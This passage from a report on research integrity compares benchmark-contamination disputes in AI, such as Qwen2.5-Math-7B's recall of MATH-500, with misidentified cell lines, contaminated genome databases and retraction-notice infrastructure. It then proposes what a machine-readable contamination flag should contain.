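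The dispute has continued in new papers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which cites the rebuttal, investigates how this kind of training activates memorisation shortcuts. Researchers who follow the topic will find these papers, but a reader of one of the original studies may not know about the dispute.

### A retraction over leakage in cancer research

In a case from biology, a journal did act on a flawed paper. In 2020, Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that machine-learning models could distinguish types of cancer by the microbial DNA in patients' tissue and blood. In 2023, Gihawi, Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported two major errors in *mBio*. Poore and colleagues had mistaken large amounts of human DNA for bacterial DNA. A step meant to make samples from different laboratories comparable had also given each cancer type an artificial signature,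 even for microbes with no detected DNA.

The artificial signature was a form of leakage, because it added information about the correct answer to the models' input data. The models could then score very well without detecting any real microbial difference. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, about eight months after the critique appeared in *mBio*, because the analysis no longer supported the paper's conclusions.

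The critics had the original data and could trace the error through each step, so they could make a stronger case than Wu and colleagues. In the Qwen dispute, outsiders had to infer exposure from a model's output. *Nature* also had an editor with the authority to mark the paper, whereas some of the work in the Qwen dispute existed only as preprints. Even so, more than four years passed between the *Nature* paper's publication and its retraction.

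### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers would assess challenges to earlier papers and the conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they dispute. They see the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS as a precedent, because the conference created it for valuable work that the main track did not reward enough.

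They argue that critics currently have poor options. Main-track reviewers may have no interest in the disputed paper or may have connections with its authors. Blog posts and social media reach people quickly, but no independent expert has to check them. One researcher found that a new training method looked better than an older one only because the older one was badly tuned. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a paper about it. Other venues attract less attention, and a critique in the online journal *Distill* has received about 2% as many citations as the paper it disputed.

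The proposed track would cover results that other researchers can reproduce as well as those they can't. This matters for contamination because an inflated score is often reproducible. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, addressed a central claim, helped improve the record and concerned influential work.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections:

- Conferences already accept important critiques. One award-winning study found that many supposed advances in deep reinforcement learning were not improvements. The reply is that it came out up to six years after the papers it examined, when researchers had already wasted a lot of time.
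- The track could attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would exclude these through the review criteria and let the criticised authors respond.
- The critiques could be wrong. Researchers who disputed a defence against attacks on image classifiers later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between reviewers, critics and the original authors.

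The last objection is especially relevant to contamination because detection tests often disagree. A peer-reviewed critique carries more authority than a blog post, so a false accusation in one would do more damage. The original authors can point out mistakes about their experiment, but if they used a closed model, they may know no more about its training data than the critic does.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the case for the track rests largely on anecdotes. Several of their examples come from disputes they took part in, including ones about brain-like patterns in neural networks and about training models on other models' output. The examples show that critics find the present system frustrating, but not how often flawed papers go uncorrected.

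The requirement that critiques concern influential work would also exclude many contamination cases. If a contaminated model affected 50 little-known papers, the conference might reject a critique of any one of them as too minor. It would be more likely to accept a critique of the model and benchmark that listed all 50. The conference would still need to link that critique to each paper, and the papers would not change unless their authors revised them.

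### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has since adopted part of the idea by trying out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), a long-running programme for checking published results, as an official track in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the challenge began mainly as workshops attached to conferences and held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025. This year's papers are to be presented in Sydney between 6 and 13 December.

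NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts successful, partial and failed replications, as well as studies of whether a claim generalises beyond the original experiment. A contamination study like Wu and colleagues' could count as a generalisation study if it tested a published claim on new problems or other models.

Authors must first have their paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions throughout the year. For the 2026 track, TMLR had to accept the paper between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. The MLRC organisers then check mainly that the paper fits the track. Because TMLR reviews year-round, reviewers have more time than a conference deadline would allow, and the critique has passed journal review before it reaches a large audience.

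The track covers only claims published since 2025, so a study focused on the 2023 CoNLL-2003 papers would be ineligible. Its papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's. The call includes no commitment to link them to the work they examine or to give the original authors a formal right to respond, which were two of the main features of the proposed refutations track.

### Right of reply and legal risk

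Authors need a chance to respond before a notice appears, partly because they may have evidence that the critic lacks. They may know which version of a model they tested, or have results on private questions. The 2025 COPE guidelines added a section on communicating with authors, and the ACL's procedure gives them two chances to reply. A critic who posts a preprint doesn't have to seek a response, so Wu and colleagues could publish their challenge without any editor asking Shao and colleagues to reply.

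Authors' right of reply should not let them block action on a paper. Those who benefit from a disputed result have a reason to delay, and in contamination cases they can truthfully say that they are waiting to hear from the model's developer. COPE's approach is a reasonable compromise because an editor can publish an expression of concern while the authors look for an answer.

Critics also risk being sued. In a well-known case from 2023, the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons used their blog, Data Colada, to publish evidence that they believed showed fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the three researchers and Harvard for at least $25 million, alleging defamation among other claims.

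In September 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed all the claims against the three bloggers but let part of the case against Harvard continue. The judge treated the bloggers' conclusions as opinions based on evidence they had shown to readers, and US law protects such opinions. But the case had lasted more than a year, and supporters had raised several hundred thousand dollars for the bloggers' defence. A volunteer who maintains a contamination registry might withdraw a well-founded entry to avoid such costs.

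The ruling is a limited precedent, since other courts do not have to follow it and defamation law differs between countries, but it suggests how to word a notice. A notice could report that "the model completed 273 of 500 test questions from the first 60% of each", which readers can check, but a recitation test cannot support the accusation that "the developer trained on the test to cheat", because it cannot prove intent. A notice that gives the evidence, the method and the authors' reply would be fairer to the people it names and easier to defend in court.

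## How biology handled misidentified cell lines

Biologists have known since the 1960s that some of their papers report results on the wrong cells. Much of their research uses cell lines, populations of cells that can keep dividing indefinitely in the laboratory. Laboratories share these lines, and a culture may not contain the cells named on its label. A careful study of liver cells can therefore turn out to be a study of cervical cancer cells, much as a zero-shot result in NLP can come from a model already trained on labelled examples. Biologists now have a register of misidentified lines, an agreed test of a line's identity and journals that require the test. These measures have done more to prevent new errors than to flag affected papers already in print.

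### How HeLa cells took over other lines

The first human cell line came from Henrietta Lacks, a patient with cervical cancer, in 1951. Laboratories exchanged these HeLa cells informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to the review *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*. If a few fast-growing cells get into another culture, they can outgrow and replace the original cells without anyone noticing.

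In 1968, Stanley Gartler reported that 19 supposedly independent human cell lines were HeLa (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, *Cell line authentication*, 2022). Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40 cultures. Other scientists reacted to both men with disbelief and resentment.

A mix-up does the most damage if it happens while a laboratory is establishing a line, because no authentic cells survive and everyone who later obtains the line gets the wrong ones. A mix-up after the line has been distributed affects only some stocks.

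*Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* reports tests of six cell lines widely used to study adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer. Three were HeLa, one was a human bladder cancer, one came from a mouse and one from a rat. The laboratory had never grown HeLa alongside these cultures, so the cells must have been misidentified already when they arrived.

### How a line gets onto the register

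Amanda Capes-Davis, Ian Freshney and colleagues collected the known cases in *Check your cultures! A list of cross-contaminated or misidentified cell lines* (2010). The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteer scientists formed in 2012, now maintains the list. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) reached its 14th version in February 2026, with 608 lines, of which 560 have no known authentic stock. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 of the register's entries.

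ICLAC's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set out the procedure:

1. Anyone can report a line.
2. The report goes to the members, of whom there can be at most 25, for a vote. A member who doesn't respond counts as agreeing.
3. If a member challenges the report, the committee reviews the data and decides.
4. The line goes into Table 1 if no authentic stock is known, or Table 2 if some exists.
5. Anyone can ask for a change later. The committee can move an entry between the tables, withdraw it, or set it aside until more data are available.

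The committee reviews test results and the line's recorded origin and history. It adds a line only if the evidence makes a strong case, according to ICLAC's *Did you notice the name change?*. If a line looks suspicious but there is no DNA profile to compare it with, the committee waits. Only members can see the list of lines that need more data. This avoids prematurely labelling a sound line as misidentified, but researchers get no warning about doubtful ones. The LM Contamination Index, by contrast, publishes a "suspicious" label.

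A cell line's behavior is not enough to identify it. The line called "Chang liver" is HeLa, although it has been reported to produce liver-specific markers.

ICLAC released versions 12 and 13 of its register of misidentified cell lines in January 2023 and April 2024 (ICLAC, 2024). Version 14 followed almost 22 months after version 13 and added 15 lines with no known authentic stock (ICLAC, 2026). One of them, COLO 704, had been listed as the contaminant of another line, so the committee had to correct that entry too.

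Weiskirchen (2026) notes in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* that some entries in the register rest on extensive testing and others on limited data. The entries cite the reports of misidentification but do not blame particular authors or institutions, which probably reduces disputes.

Like the AI databases, ICLAC relies on volunteers, but its members must renew their membership every two years, and partner organisations let staff spend working time on the committee.

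### DNA profiling as an agreed test

The standard test for human cell lines is short tandem repeat (STR) profiling. At certain places in the genome, a short piece of DNA, typically three to five letters long, repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies between people. A laboratory counts the repeats at 13 or more of these places and compares the counts with those from the donor's tissue or a reference profile of the line. The American National Standards Institute published a standard for the test in 2011 and updated it in 2021.

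Each version found at one of these places is called an allele. One common way to compare two profiles is the Tanabe score:

score = 2 × shared alleles / (alleles in the sample + alleles in the reference)

*Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026), written by employees of commercial testing companies, describes a customer's sample of cells labelled CHP-212. At the 16 places compared, the sample had 38 alleles and the reference profile had 27, all of which were also in the sample. The score was 2 × 27 / (38 + 27), or 83%. This counted as "related" because it was above the laboratory's inconclusive range of 59% to 80%.

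But the 11 extra alleles made the analysts suspect a mixture. They searched a public database and found that a second line, NCI-H1299, accounted for all of them. The culture had technically passed the test, although it contained both lines.

STR profiling cannot show which tissue the cells came from, and the human version does not detect animal cells. It also needs a reference profile, and none was publicly available for 7% of the samples that the company NorthGene received for authentication in 2025.

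A clean result can also change as databases grow. Souren and colleagues describe SPC-A1, a supposed lung cancer line whose profile at first matched nothing on record. Two years later, an updated database showed that SPC-A1 was a known liver cancer line.

### What journals and funders require

In 2007, Roland Nardone proposed requiring researchers to authenticate their cell lines before they could receive a grant or publish. Editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* tried to organise a group of journals and funders around this rule. Those they approached declined, saying that authors and reviewers were responsible for avoiding the problem.

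The journal introduced its own rule in 2010. Authors must now supply a test report no more than three years old for each human cell line, or proof of a recent purchase from a supplier that guarantees the line's identity. A qualified staff member checks the documents before peer review.

Souren and colleagues, several of whom work for the journal, recorded what these checks found between July 2018 and June 2021. The checks covered 747 manuscripts and 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid documents. Staff found that 216 lines (5.2%) were misidentified, and there may have been more, because authors never supplied valid documents for about a quarter of the lines. About 58% of the 216 are now listed in a public database as misidentified with no authentic stock, so a search would reveal them. Most of the others could be found only by testing.

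The journal rejected 35 of the manuscripts for severe problems with cell lines. Six of these came with clearly falsified documents, such as altered test results or fake invoices.

Souren and colleagues also tracked 63 manuscripts with these problems after the journal rejected them. All the manuscripts' authors had been told what was wrong. Other journals published 50 of the manuscripts, and 45 still included the data from the misidentified lines. In five cases, the authors had renamed the line.

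Other publishers have been less strict. *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (Fusenig et al., 2017) lists journals' policies. The *Nature* journals required authentication, while more than 200 BioMed Central journals only encouraged it. Some funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and Cancer Research UK, ask grant applicants for proof of authentication, so they can catch a misidentified cell line before anyone has done the experiment.

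### Identifiers that come with a warning

In February 2014, 25 journals began asking authors for research resource identifiers (RRIDs), as *A decade of GigaScience* recounts. An RRID is a unique code for a research material or tool, and the scheme has included cell lines since 2016. The code for HeLa, for example, is CVCL_0030. To find a code, authors look up the line on a website. The website displays a warning if the line is known to be misidentified, so even authors who had not thought to check will see it.

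To test whether RRIDs make a difference, Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, used software to find cell-line names in the methods sections of about two million open-access papers. The software found 305,161 names in 150,459 papers, and 8.7% of them were on a list of problematic lines. In 634 papers whose authors had supplied RRIDs, 50 of 1,502 lines (3.3%) were on the list. Under the strictest way of matching names, the figure for the general literature fell to 5.1%, still significantly higher than in the papers with RRIDs.

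The journals that published papers with RRIDs were no better than others overall, so the choice of journal does not explain the difference. But the study did not assign authors to use RRIDs, and those who supplied them may have been more careful anyway. Some may have copied the RRID from another paper without seeing the warning. The study measured what authors reported, so it cannot show whether they stopped using a problematic line or only left it out of the paper. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result, since they helped build the register and databases behind the warnings.

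A paper that uses a cell line on the list is not necessarily wrong. Babic and colleagues examined the 50 lines in the RRID papers. One was a typing error. In 13 cases, only some stocks of the line are contaminated, and in 11 of those the authors had bought it from a stock centre that holds the authentic version. Only about ten of the 50 needed a closer look.

### Newer measurements

Later studies suggest that misidentification has become less common but has not disappeared. Their figures are not directly comparable, because they count different things.

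| Source | What it examined | Misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Souren and colleagues | Lines in manuscripts considered by one journal, 2018–2021 | 5.2% of lines |
| *Misspellings or "miscellings"* (2024) | 36 recent papers on one small RNA molecule, miR-145 | 17% of papers |
| Ralston and Haskayne | Lines sent to one testing company in 2024 | 4.7% of lines |
| Ralston and Haskayne | Lines sent to the same company in 2025 | 2.4% of lines |

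The fall from 4.7% to 2.4% covers only two years and one company's customers, mostly in western Europe. These customers may be unusually careful, or may send cells because they already suspect a problem. None of the misidentified lines was on the ICLAC register, so the mix-ups probably happened in the customers' own laboratories. A register cannot prevent such errors, because it lists only cases that somebody has already found.

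Wytske Hepkema, Willem Halffman and colleagues provided the broadest evidence of improvement by studying nearly two million papers. They found that the use of faulty cell lines, antibodies and laboratory animals had fallen in recent years and credited journals' checks, according to Vox's *research based on wrong cells still published despite improvements by journals*.

### The papers already in print

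Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many published papers used misidentified cells. They searched a large database for papers linked to the 451 lines that then had no known authentic stock. For 255 of these lines, they found the paper that first described the line and collected the papers citing it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the lines' names, leaving out names such as "OF" that produced too many false matches.

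A literature search found 32,755 papers that used misidentified cell lines, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Other researchers had cited these papers more than 500,000 times. Checks of random samples suggested that at most 10% of the papers were included by mistake. The total is still probably too low, because authors often name their cell lines only in the body of a paper. Not all of these papers reached a wrong conclusion, because some experiments would work with almost any human cells.

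Horbach and Halffman also looked at what happened after particular lines were shown to be misidentified. In 2001, other researchers showed that ALVA-31, a supposedly separate prostate cancer line, was identical to an older line called PC-3. Of the 22 papers on ALVA-31 published after that, 20 used the line, and only two mentioned the problem. One group repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 to show that the effect was not specific to one type of cell, but it was comparing the line with itself.

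No one knows how many of the 32,755 papers have received a notice. Horbach and Halffman say that journals rarely correct or retract papers for this problem. Nine years later, Ralston and Haskayne report that retractions are still few and that the more common response is to mention the error in a new publication, which may not be clearly linked to the old one. Souren and colleagues say that their journal is correcting papers it published before it tightened its checks, but do not say how many.

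In *Retraction* (2026), the editors of *PLOS One* withdrew a paper on the spread of ovarian cancer. Two of its four "ovarian" lines were HeLa, and the editors cited the ICLAC register. The corresponding author replied that the misidentification did not invalidate the paper's findings about how the studied gene works. The editors also had unresolved concerns about duplicated images, so the case does not show whether the wrong cells alone would have led to a retraction.

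Horbach and Halffman advise against retracting most of the papers. Nearly all the errors were honest, and some researchers had written more than a hundred of the papers. Horbach and Halffman instead propose an expression of concern that names the line, says that it "is known to be misidentified and is actually Y", and links to the evidence. Expert readers would then judge what the error means for the conclusions. Journals could do this quickly for many papers because nobody would have to reinvestigate each one. However, Souren and colleagues found that publishing errata takes a lot of time. They support Horbach and Halffman's second proposal, to link cell-line databases directly to the papers that used each line.

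### Contaminated genomes in public databases

Genome databases have a related problem, but their curators can sometimes mark or remove faulty entries themselves. GenBank is a public archive of DNA sequences run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) with partners abroad. A genome in the archive should contain DNA from only one species, but DNA from bacteria, laboratory staff or other samples often gets in during sequencing. Researchers who use the contaminated genome may draw false conclusions about how species are related.

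In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) looked for stretches of DNA that closely matched a species from a different kingdom, such as bacterial DNA in an animal's genome. They found 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank and 114,035 in RefSeq, NCBI's more selective, curated collection. The turkey genome was the worst case in RefSeq. They told its submitters, who removed the foreign fragments and released a clean version.

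In Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues (2024), *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*, NCBI staff describe how they screen genomes for contamination. In 2022, their older software found contamination in about one in ten genomes submitted for bacteria and similar organisms, and in more than one in three for animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. A newer program, FCS-GX, flagged about 0.16% of all the DNA in GenBank as suspect, and half of that came from only 161 genomes. NCBI began using FCS-GX on new submissions in May 2023.

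The curators' options for older entries depend on the database. GenBank is an archive, and they need a submitter's permission to change or remove a sequence, so they added a "contaminated" label to 409 of the worst genomes. In RefSeq, they could replace or remove entries, and they cut the amount of contaminated DNA from its 2020 peak by 90% for complex organisms and 53% for the rest. Users can choose between the full archive and the cleaner collection.

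AI researchers could organise benchmark results in the same way. An archive would keep every published score with any flags attached, and a smaller collection would include only scores that had passed specified checks.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In both fields, many papers depend on a shared input that their authors did not make. The authors may have done everything else correctly, so a notice should describe the input without accusing them. One finding about a cell line or a model can affect hundreds of papers, so a central register is more efficient than investigating each paper separately. The ALVA-31 case suggests that a register is not enough, because researchers kept using the line without mentioning its true identity. A warning that authors see while preparing a paper, as with RRIDs, seems more promising.

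AI has no equivalent of STR profiling for closed models. Any competent laboratory with a vial of the cells can run the test and repeat it, but users of a closed model have only its output, and the available contamination tests often disagree. The comparison works better for models with public training data, which anyone can search for exact copies of a benchmark.

Contamination is also more complicated to record than misidentification. A cell line usually either comes from the stated donor or doesn't, although mixtures exist, but a model may have seen all of one benchmark, part of another and none of a third. A registry therefore has to record each pair of model and benchmark separately. The models and benchmarks in the Evaluation Cards collection alone make about 3.7 million possible pairs, compared with 608 cell lines on the ICLAC register.

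Correcting the label also achieves less in AI. If the liver cells in a paper turn out to be HeLa, the measurements may still be valid for HeLa. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how well a model handles new questions, and a note that the test questions were in its training data does not reveal what it would have scored without them. Someone has to run the model on new questions to find out.

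That may soon become impossible, because AI companies replace models within months and eventually withdraw the old ones. Biologists still use cell lines from the 1950s and 1960s, so a register updated every year or two remains useful to people choosing cells for an experiment. At that pace, an AI registry would often list a model only after most researchers had moved on to its successor, and its entries would mainly help people who read or cite the older papers.

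## How retraction notices reach later readers

Scientific publishers have a system for getting retraction notices to people who later read or cite a paper. The publisher posts the notice on its website, and from there it goes to shared databases, search indexes and reference managers. Contamination warnings have no such system, but they would have to follow much the same route to reach later readers.

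### From the publisher to Crossref

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) is a voluntary guide from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body. It covers how to announce a retraction, but not when to issue one. Under the guide, the publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to begin with "Retracted". The publisher should also watermark the PDF, make the notice free to read, and link the notice and the paper to each other.

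The publisher should then alert the databases that received the paper and, where feasible, the people responsible for works that rely heavily on it, such as meta-analyses. An expression of concern also needs a prominent link, but publishers don't usually change the title or watermark the PDF, so a citation copied from the page doesn't show the concern. The guide does not cover errata and corrections.

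Most databases get information about retractions through Crossref, a membership organisation that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly documents. According to Crossref's *Registering updates*, the publisher normally issues the notice as a separate document with its own DOI and names the paper's DOI in the notice's record. Crossref then links the paper's record to the notice. One notice can cover several papers. Crossref advises against changing a paper without a separate notice, because readers then can't tell how their copy differs from the new one.

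### The Retraction Watch database

Many publishers never send Crossref information about retractions. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, built a database by searching publishers' websites and other sources. When Crossref bought the database in September 2023, it held 43,000 retractions and Crossref's records held 14,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. The combined total was about 50,000, so only about 7,000 were in both.

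The Retraction Watch database is now free to download, and Retraction Watch updates it every working day. It covered 62,735 retracted papers by 30 October 2026, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026). Each entry gives the DOI and date of both the paper and the notice, the type of notice, and one or more reasons from a fixed list. Coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*.

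Crossref also supplies these entries through its API. In an example Crossref published, a retraction of 22 April 2023 appears twice, once with "publisher" as its source and once with "retraction-watch". The second entry includes a record number, which users need to look up the reason for the retraction in the downloadable file. It also gives the notice's DOI where the paper's should be, so a program that took it literally would record the notice as having retracted itself. This may only be a mistake in the example, but the same confusion between notice and paper is common in databases that copy the data.

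### Errors in indexes and reference managers

Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. The sources disagreed about more than a fifth of the 49,924 DOIs that at least one of them listed as retracted. In an earlier analysis, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that, of the covered items listed as retracted, 32% were not marked as such in Scopus, 7% in Crossref and 4% in Web of Science.

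Some of these gaps do not deprive readers of a warning. Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items from their list by hand and found that only 115 were retracted papers. Another 59 were retraction notices, which databases are right to leave unmarked.

OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, has made two errors of this kind. Crossref's data distinguish corrections, expressions of concern and retractions, but OpenAlex has a single true-or-false field for whether a paper is retracted. For about three months from December 2023, it entered "true" for papers with any of these notices. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, discovered the problem, which affected about 2,300 papers. One was a heavily cited paper on an early COVID-19 test that had received only minor corrections. OpenAlex fixed the error on the day Hauschke and Nazarovets reported it and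 promised a way to show the other types of notice (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*).

In August 2026, OpenAlex was still marking retraction notices as if they were retracted papers. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) found this error in 94.5% of notices. OpenAlex seldom missed a paper that had been retracted, leaving only 22 of 20,779 unmarked.

Retraction notices can also reach readers through reference managers, the programs that researchers use to store papers and format citations. In *Retracted articles*, a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, a user asked whether retracted articles are identified only from the Retraction Watch database or also from Crossref's records. Some retractions appear in only one of these sources, so a program that checks just one will miss those listed only in the other.

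### PubPeer comments as early warnings

PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, lets critics post a warning before any editor reaches a decision. A comment there does not change the paper's status in Crossref or the Retraction Watch database.

The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Feet of Clay' Detector* lists papers that cite retracted work so that users can confirm each case and post it on PubPeer. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, the tool's author has commented on more than 1,700 papers in this way.

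Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers and the retractions known at the end of January 2024, and followed the papers until October 2026. Of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, 683 (0.3%) were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of the others. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still about three times as high for those that cited retracted work. But 84% of the later retractions were of papers that cited none. A comment of this kind is a reason to reread a paper, but it isn't evidence that the paper's results are wrong.

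A contamination registry could use PubPeer in the same way. Its maintainers could post a comment on each paper that relied on a suspect score, with a link to the evidence, while they waited for the authors or an editor to respond. Readers who never visit PubPeer would probably miss the comments.

### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. In the second year after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, a relative fall of nearly two-thirds, but still averaged about two citations each.

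Most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention its status. Mohasel Arjomandi cites research finding that, in articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, also puts the figure at about 5%. Some of the other authors may have known about the retraction and cited a part of the paper that was still sound, but their readers get no warning.

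*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) separates citations that editors added before a retraction from those they added later without mentioning the retraction. A check at the time of writing could prevent the later citations, but somebody has to go back and change the article to fix the earlier ones.

### Retracted papers in AI training data

Retracted papers also end up in the text that developers use to train language models. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. Gracia had registered the method in advance.

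The search by title and year produced 12,651 matches. In a first check, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which was below the standard Gracia had set. In a second check, 145 of 150 were correct. At that rate, the corpus contains an estimated 12,229 retracted papers, or about 32% of those searched for. For 115 of 145 papers checked (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

To study citations, Gracia drew a separate random sample of 400 from 52,975 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Gracia found 397 of them in OpenAlex, which marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 397 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median number of these late citations was one, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210.

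The mark was therefore in the index, but many authors either did not see it or cited the paper anyway. Some could not have seen it there because they cited the paper before OpenAlex launched in January 2022. Others may have cited it before the mark was added, since Gracia checked the marks only in October 2026.

A single AI model made nearly all the study's readings, and a person reviewed only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops related tools. Despite these weaknesses, the main counts are useful because Gracia published the data and reported the failed checks.

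Another of Gracia's experiments suggests that clear labels can help. Five language models were shown the original and corrected wording of 59 passages, nearly all from EU law, and had to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The test was easy because the labels nearly gave away the answer, and it did not show how labels in training data would affect models.

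A mark in the title may work for papers too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. In rare cases, they also described sound papers as retracted, and one answer included an invented retraction notice.

### How much publishers differ

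A notice can only travel if a publisher issues one. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch database. Six of the ten publishers show the range:

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median time to retraction | Expressions of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320.02 | 480 days | 22 |
| PLoS | 26.82 | 1,568 days | 212 |
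| IEEE | 17.70 | 41 days | 1 |
| ACM | 5.65 | 189 days | 1 |
| SAGE | 5.46 | 818 days | 467 |
| Elsevier | 3.97 | 558 days | 575 |

Publishers that look harder for problems will find more of them, so a high retraction rate does not mean that a publisher prints worse research. Hindawi's high rate reflects mass retractions after its new owner, Wiley, investigated fraudulent papers.

IEEE and ACM matter most here because they publish a lot of computing research, much of it from conferences. The database lists only one expression of concern from each. Even if it has missed some, these publishers seem to rarely issue such notices, which would suit many contaminated papers.

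IEEE and ACM retraction notices would be a poor model for contamination flags. Retraction Watch tagged 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as having limited or no information about the reason. At ACM, 348 of 354 retractions cite compromised peer review, nearly all from one incident in 2021. None cites unreliable results or conclusions, the most common reason across the ten publishers. ACM moves papers it removes altogether to a private archive, and outsiders can't find out which papers are there or why.

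### What a contamination flag would need

These failures suggest which information a contamination flag should include:

- *Persistent identifiers for the model version and the benchmark version.* Gracia's first check shows how unreliable matching by name can be. Benchmark names are ambiguous too. Gracia cites CoNLL#, a corrected version of the English CoNLL-2003 test set, so a score "on CoNLL" could refer to either. Biologists solved a similar problem by giving each cell line a code.
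- *A machine-readable status with several values.* A true-or-false field would repeat OpenAlex's mistake and treat a suspicion as proof.
- *A stated reason.* NISO only recommends that publishers record the reason in a retraction notice's metadata, because the law may limit what they can disclose. A contamination flag without its evidence would be of little use, since the tests differ so much in reliability.
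- *A date.* Readers need it to tell whether the authors of a paper could have known about the problem. A second date should show when somebody last reviewed the evidence.
- *A link to every affected result.* The link should lead to the score, because a paper may report many scores and only one may be in doubt.

A flag should also name its source. Tesseract Academy proposes treating retraction status as a dated claim from a named database, so that conflicting statuses from two databases can both be kept. This approach would suit contamination well, because two tests of the same model may give different results.

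### One case, field by field

Wu and colleagues challenged papers such as *Spurious Rewards*, citing Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recall of MATH-500 problems. The table uses this case to show how much of this information would reach later readers, listing what a flag would contain and whether Crossref's update records have a place for it.

| Field | Entry for this case | Place in a Crossref update record |
|---|---|---|
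| Model version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an identifier for the exact files | None |
| Benchmark version | MATH-500, with an identifier for the exact set of problems | None |
| Status | Exposure shown, inflation not measured | Nearest type is "expression_of_concern" |
| Reason | Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% exactly; Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% | None, but the notice itself can explain |
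| Date | Dates of the flag and the latest review | Date of the notice only |
| Source | Wu and colleagues | "publisher" or "retraction-watch" |
| Affected results | Each score of this model on MATH-500 | Whole papers, by DOI |

Suppose a registry's maintainers send this entry to the publisher of an affected paper, and the publisher agrees to issue an expression of concern. The publisher registers the notice with Crossref under the paper's DOI. Indexes that copy the record can then show that the paper has a notice and when it was issued. They can't show that the concern is about one model on one benchmark, because that detail is only in the text of the notice. A reader would have to open the notice to learn that the paper's results for Llama models, for example, are not in question.

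The warning would also reach only readers of the papers that the notice names. A researcher who finds the same model's MATH-500 score in another paper would see no warning unless somebody had added that paper to the notice. Software could use identifiers for the model and the benchmark to search for more papers, but only if authors used the same identifiers when they reported their scores. Models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would need their own entries, linked to the parent model, because they may have inherited some of the contamination.

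### What existing systems can carry

Crossref could carry part of such a flag today. Its *Crossmark registering updates* defines a status update as a change "likely to affect the crediting or interpretation of the work", and contamination can do that. Crossref's *Participating in Crossmark* lists 12 permitted types of update. None is for contamination, but "partial_retraction" could describe a paper that has lost one of its two claims. Publishers can add anything that doesn't fit the list as an "assertion", an extra piece of information attached to the record. They could name the model and benchmark there, but other software could not interpret the entry until publishers agreed on a format.

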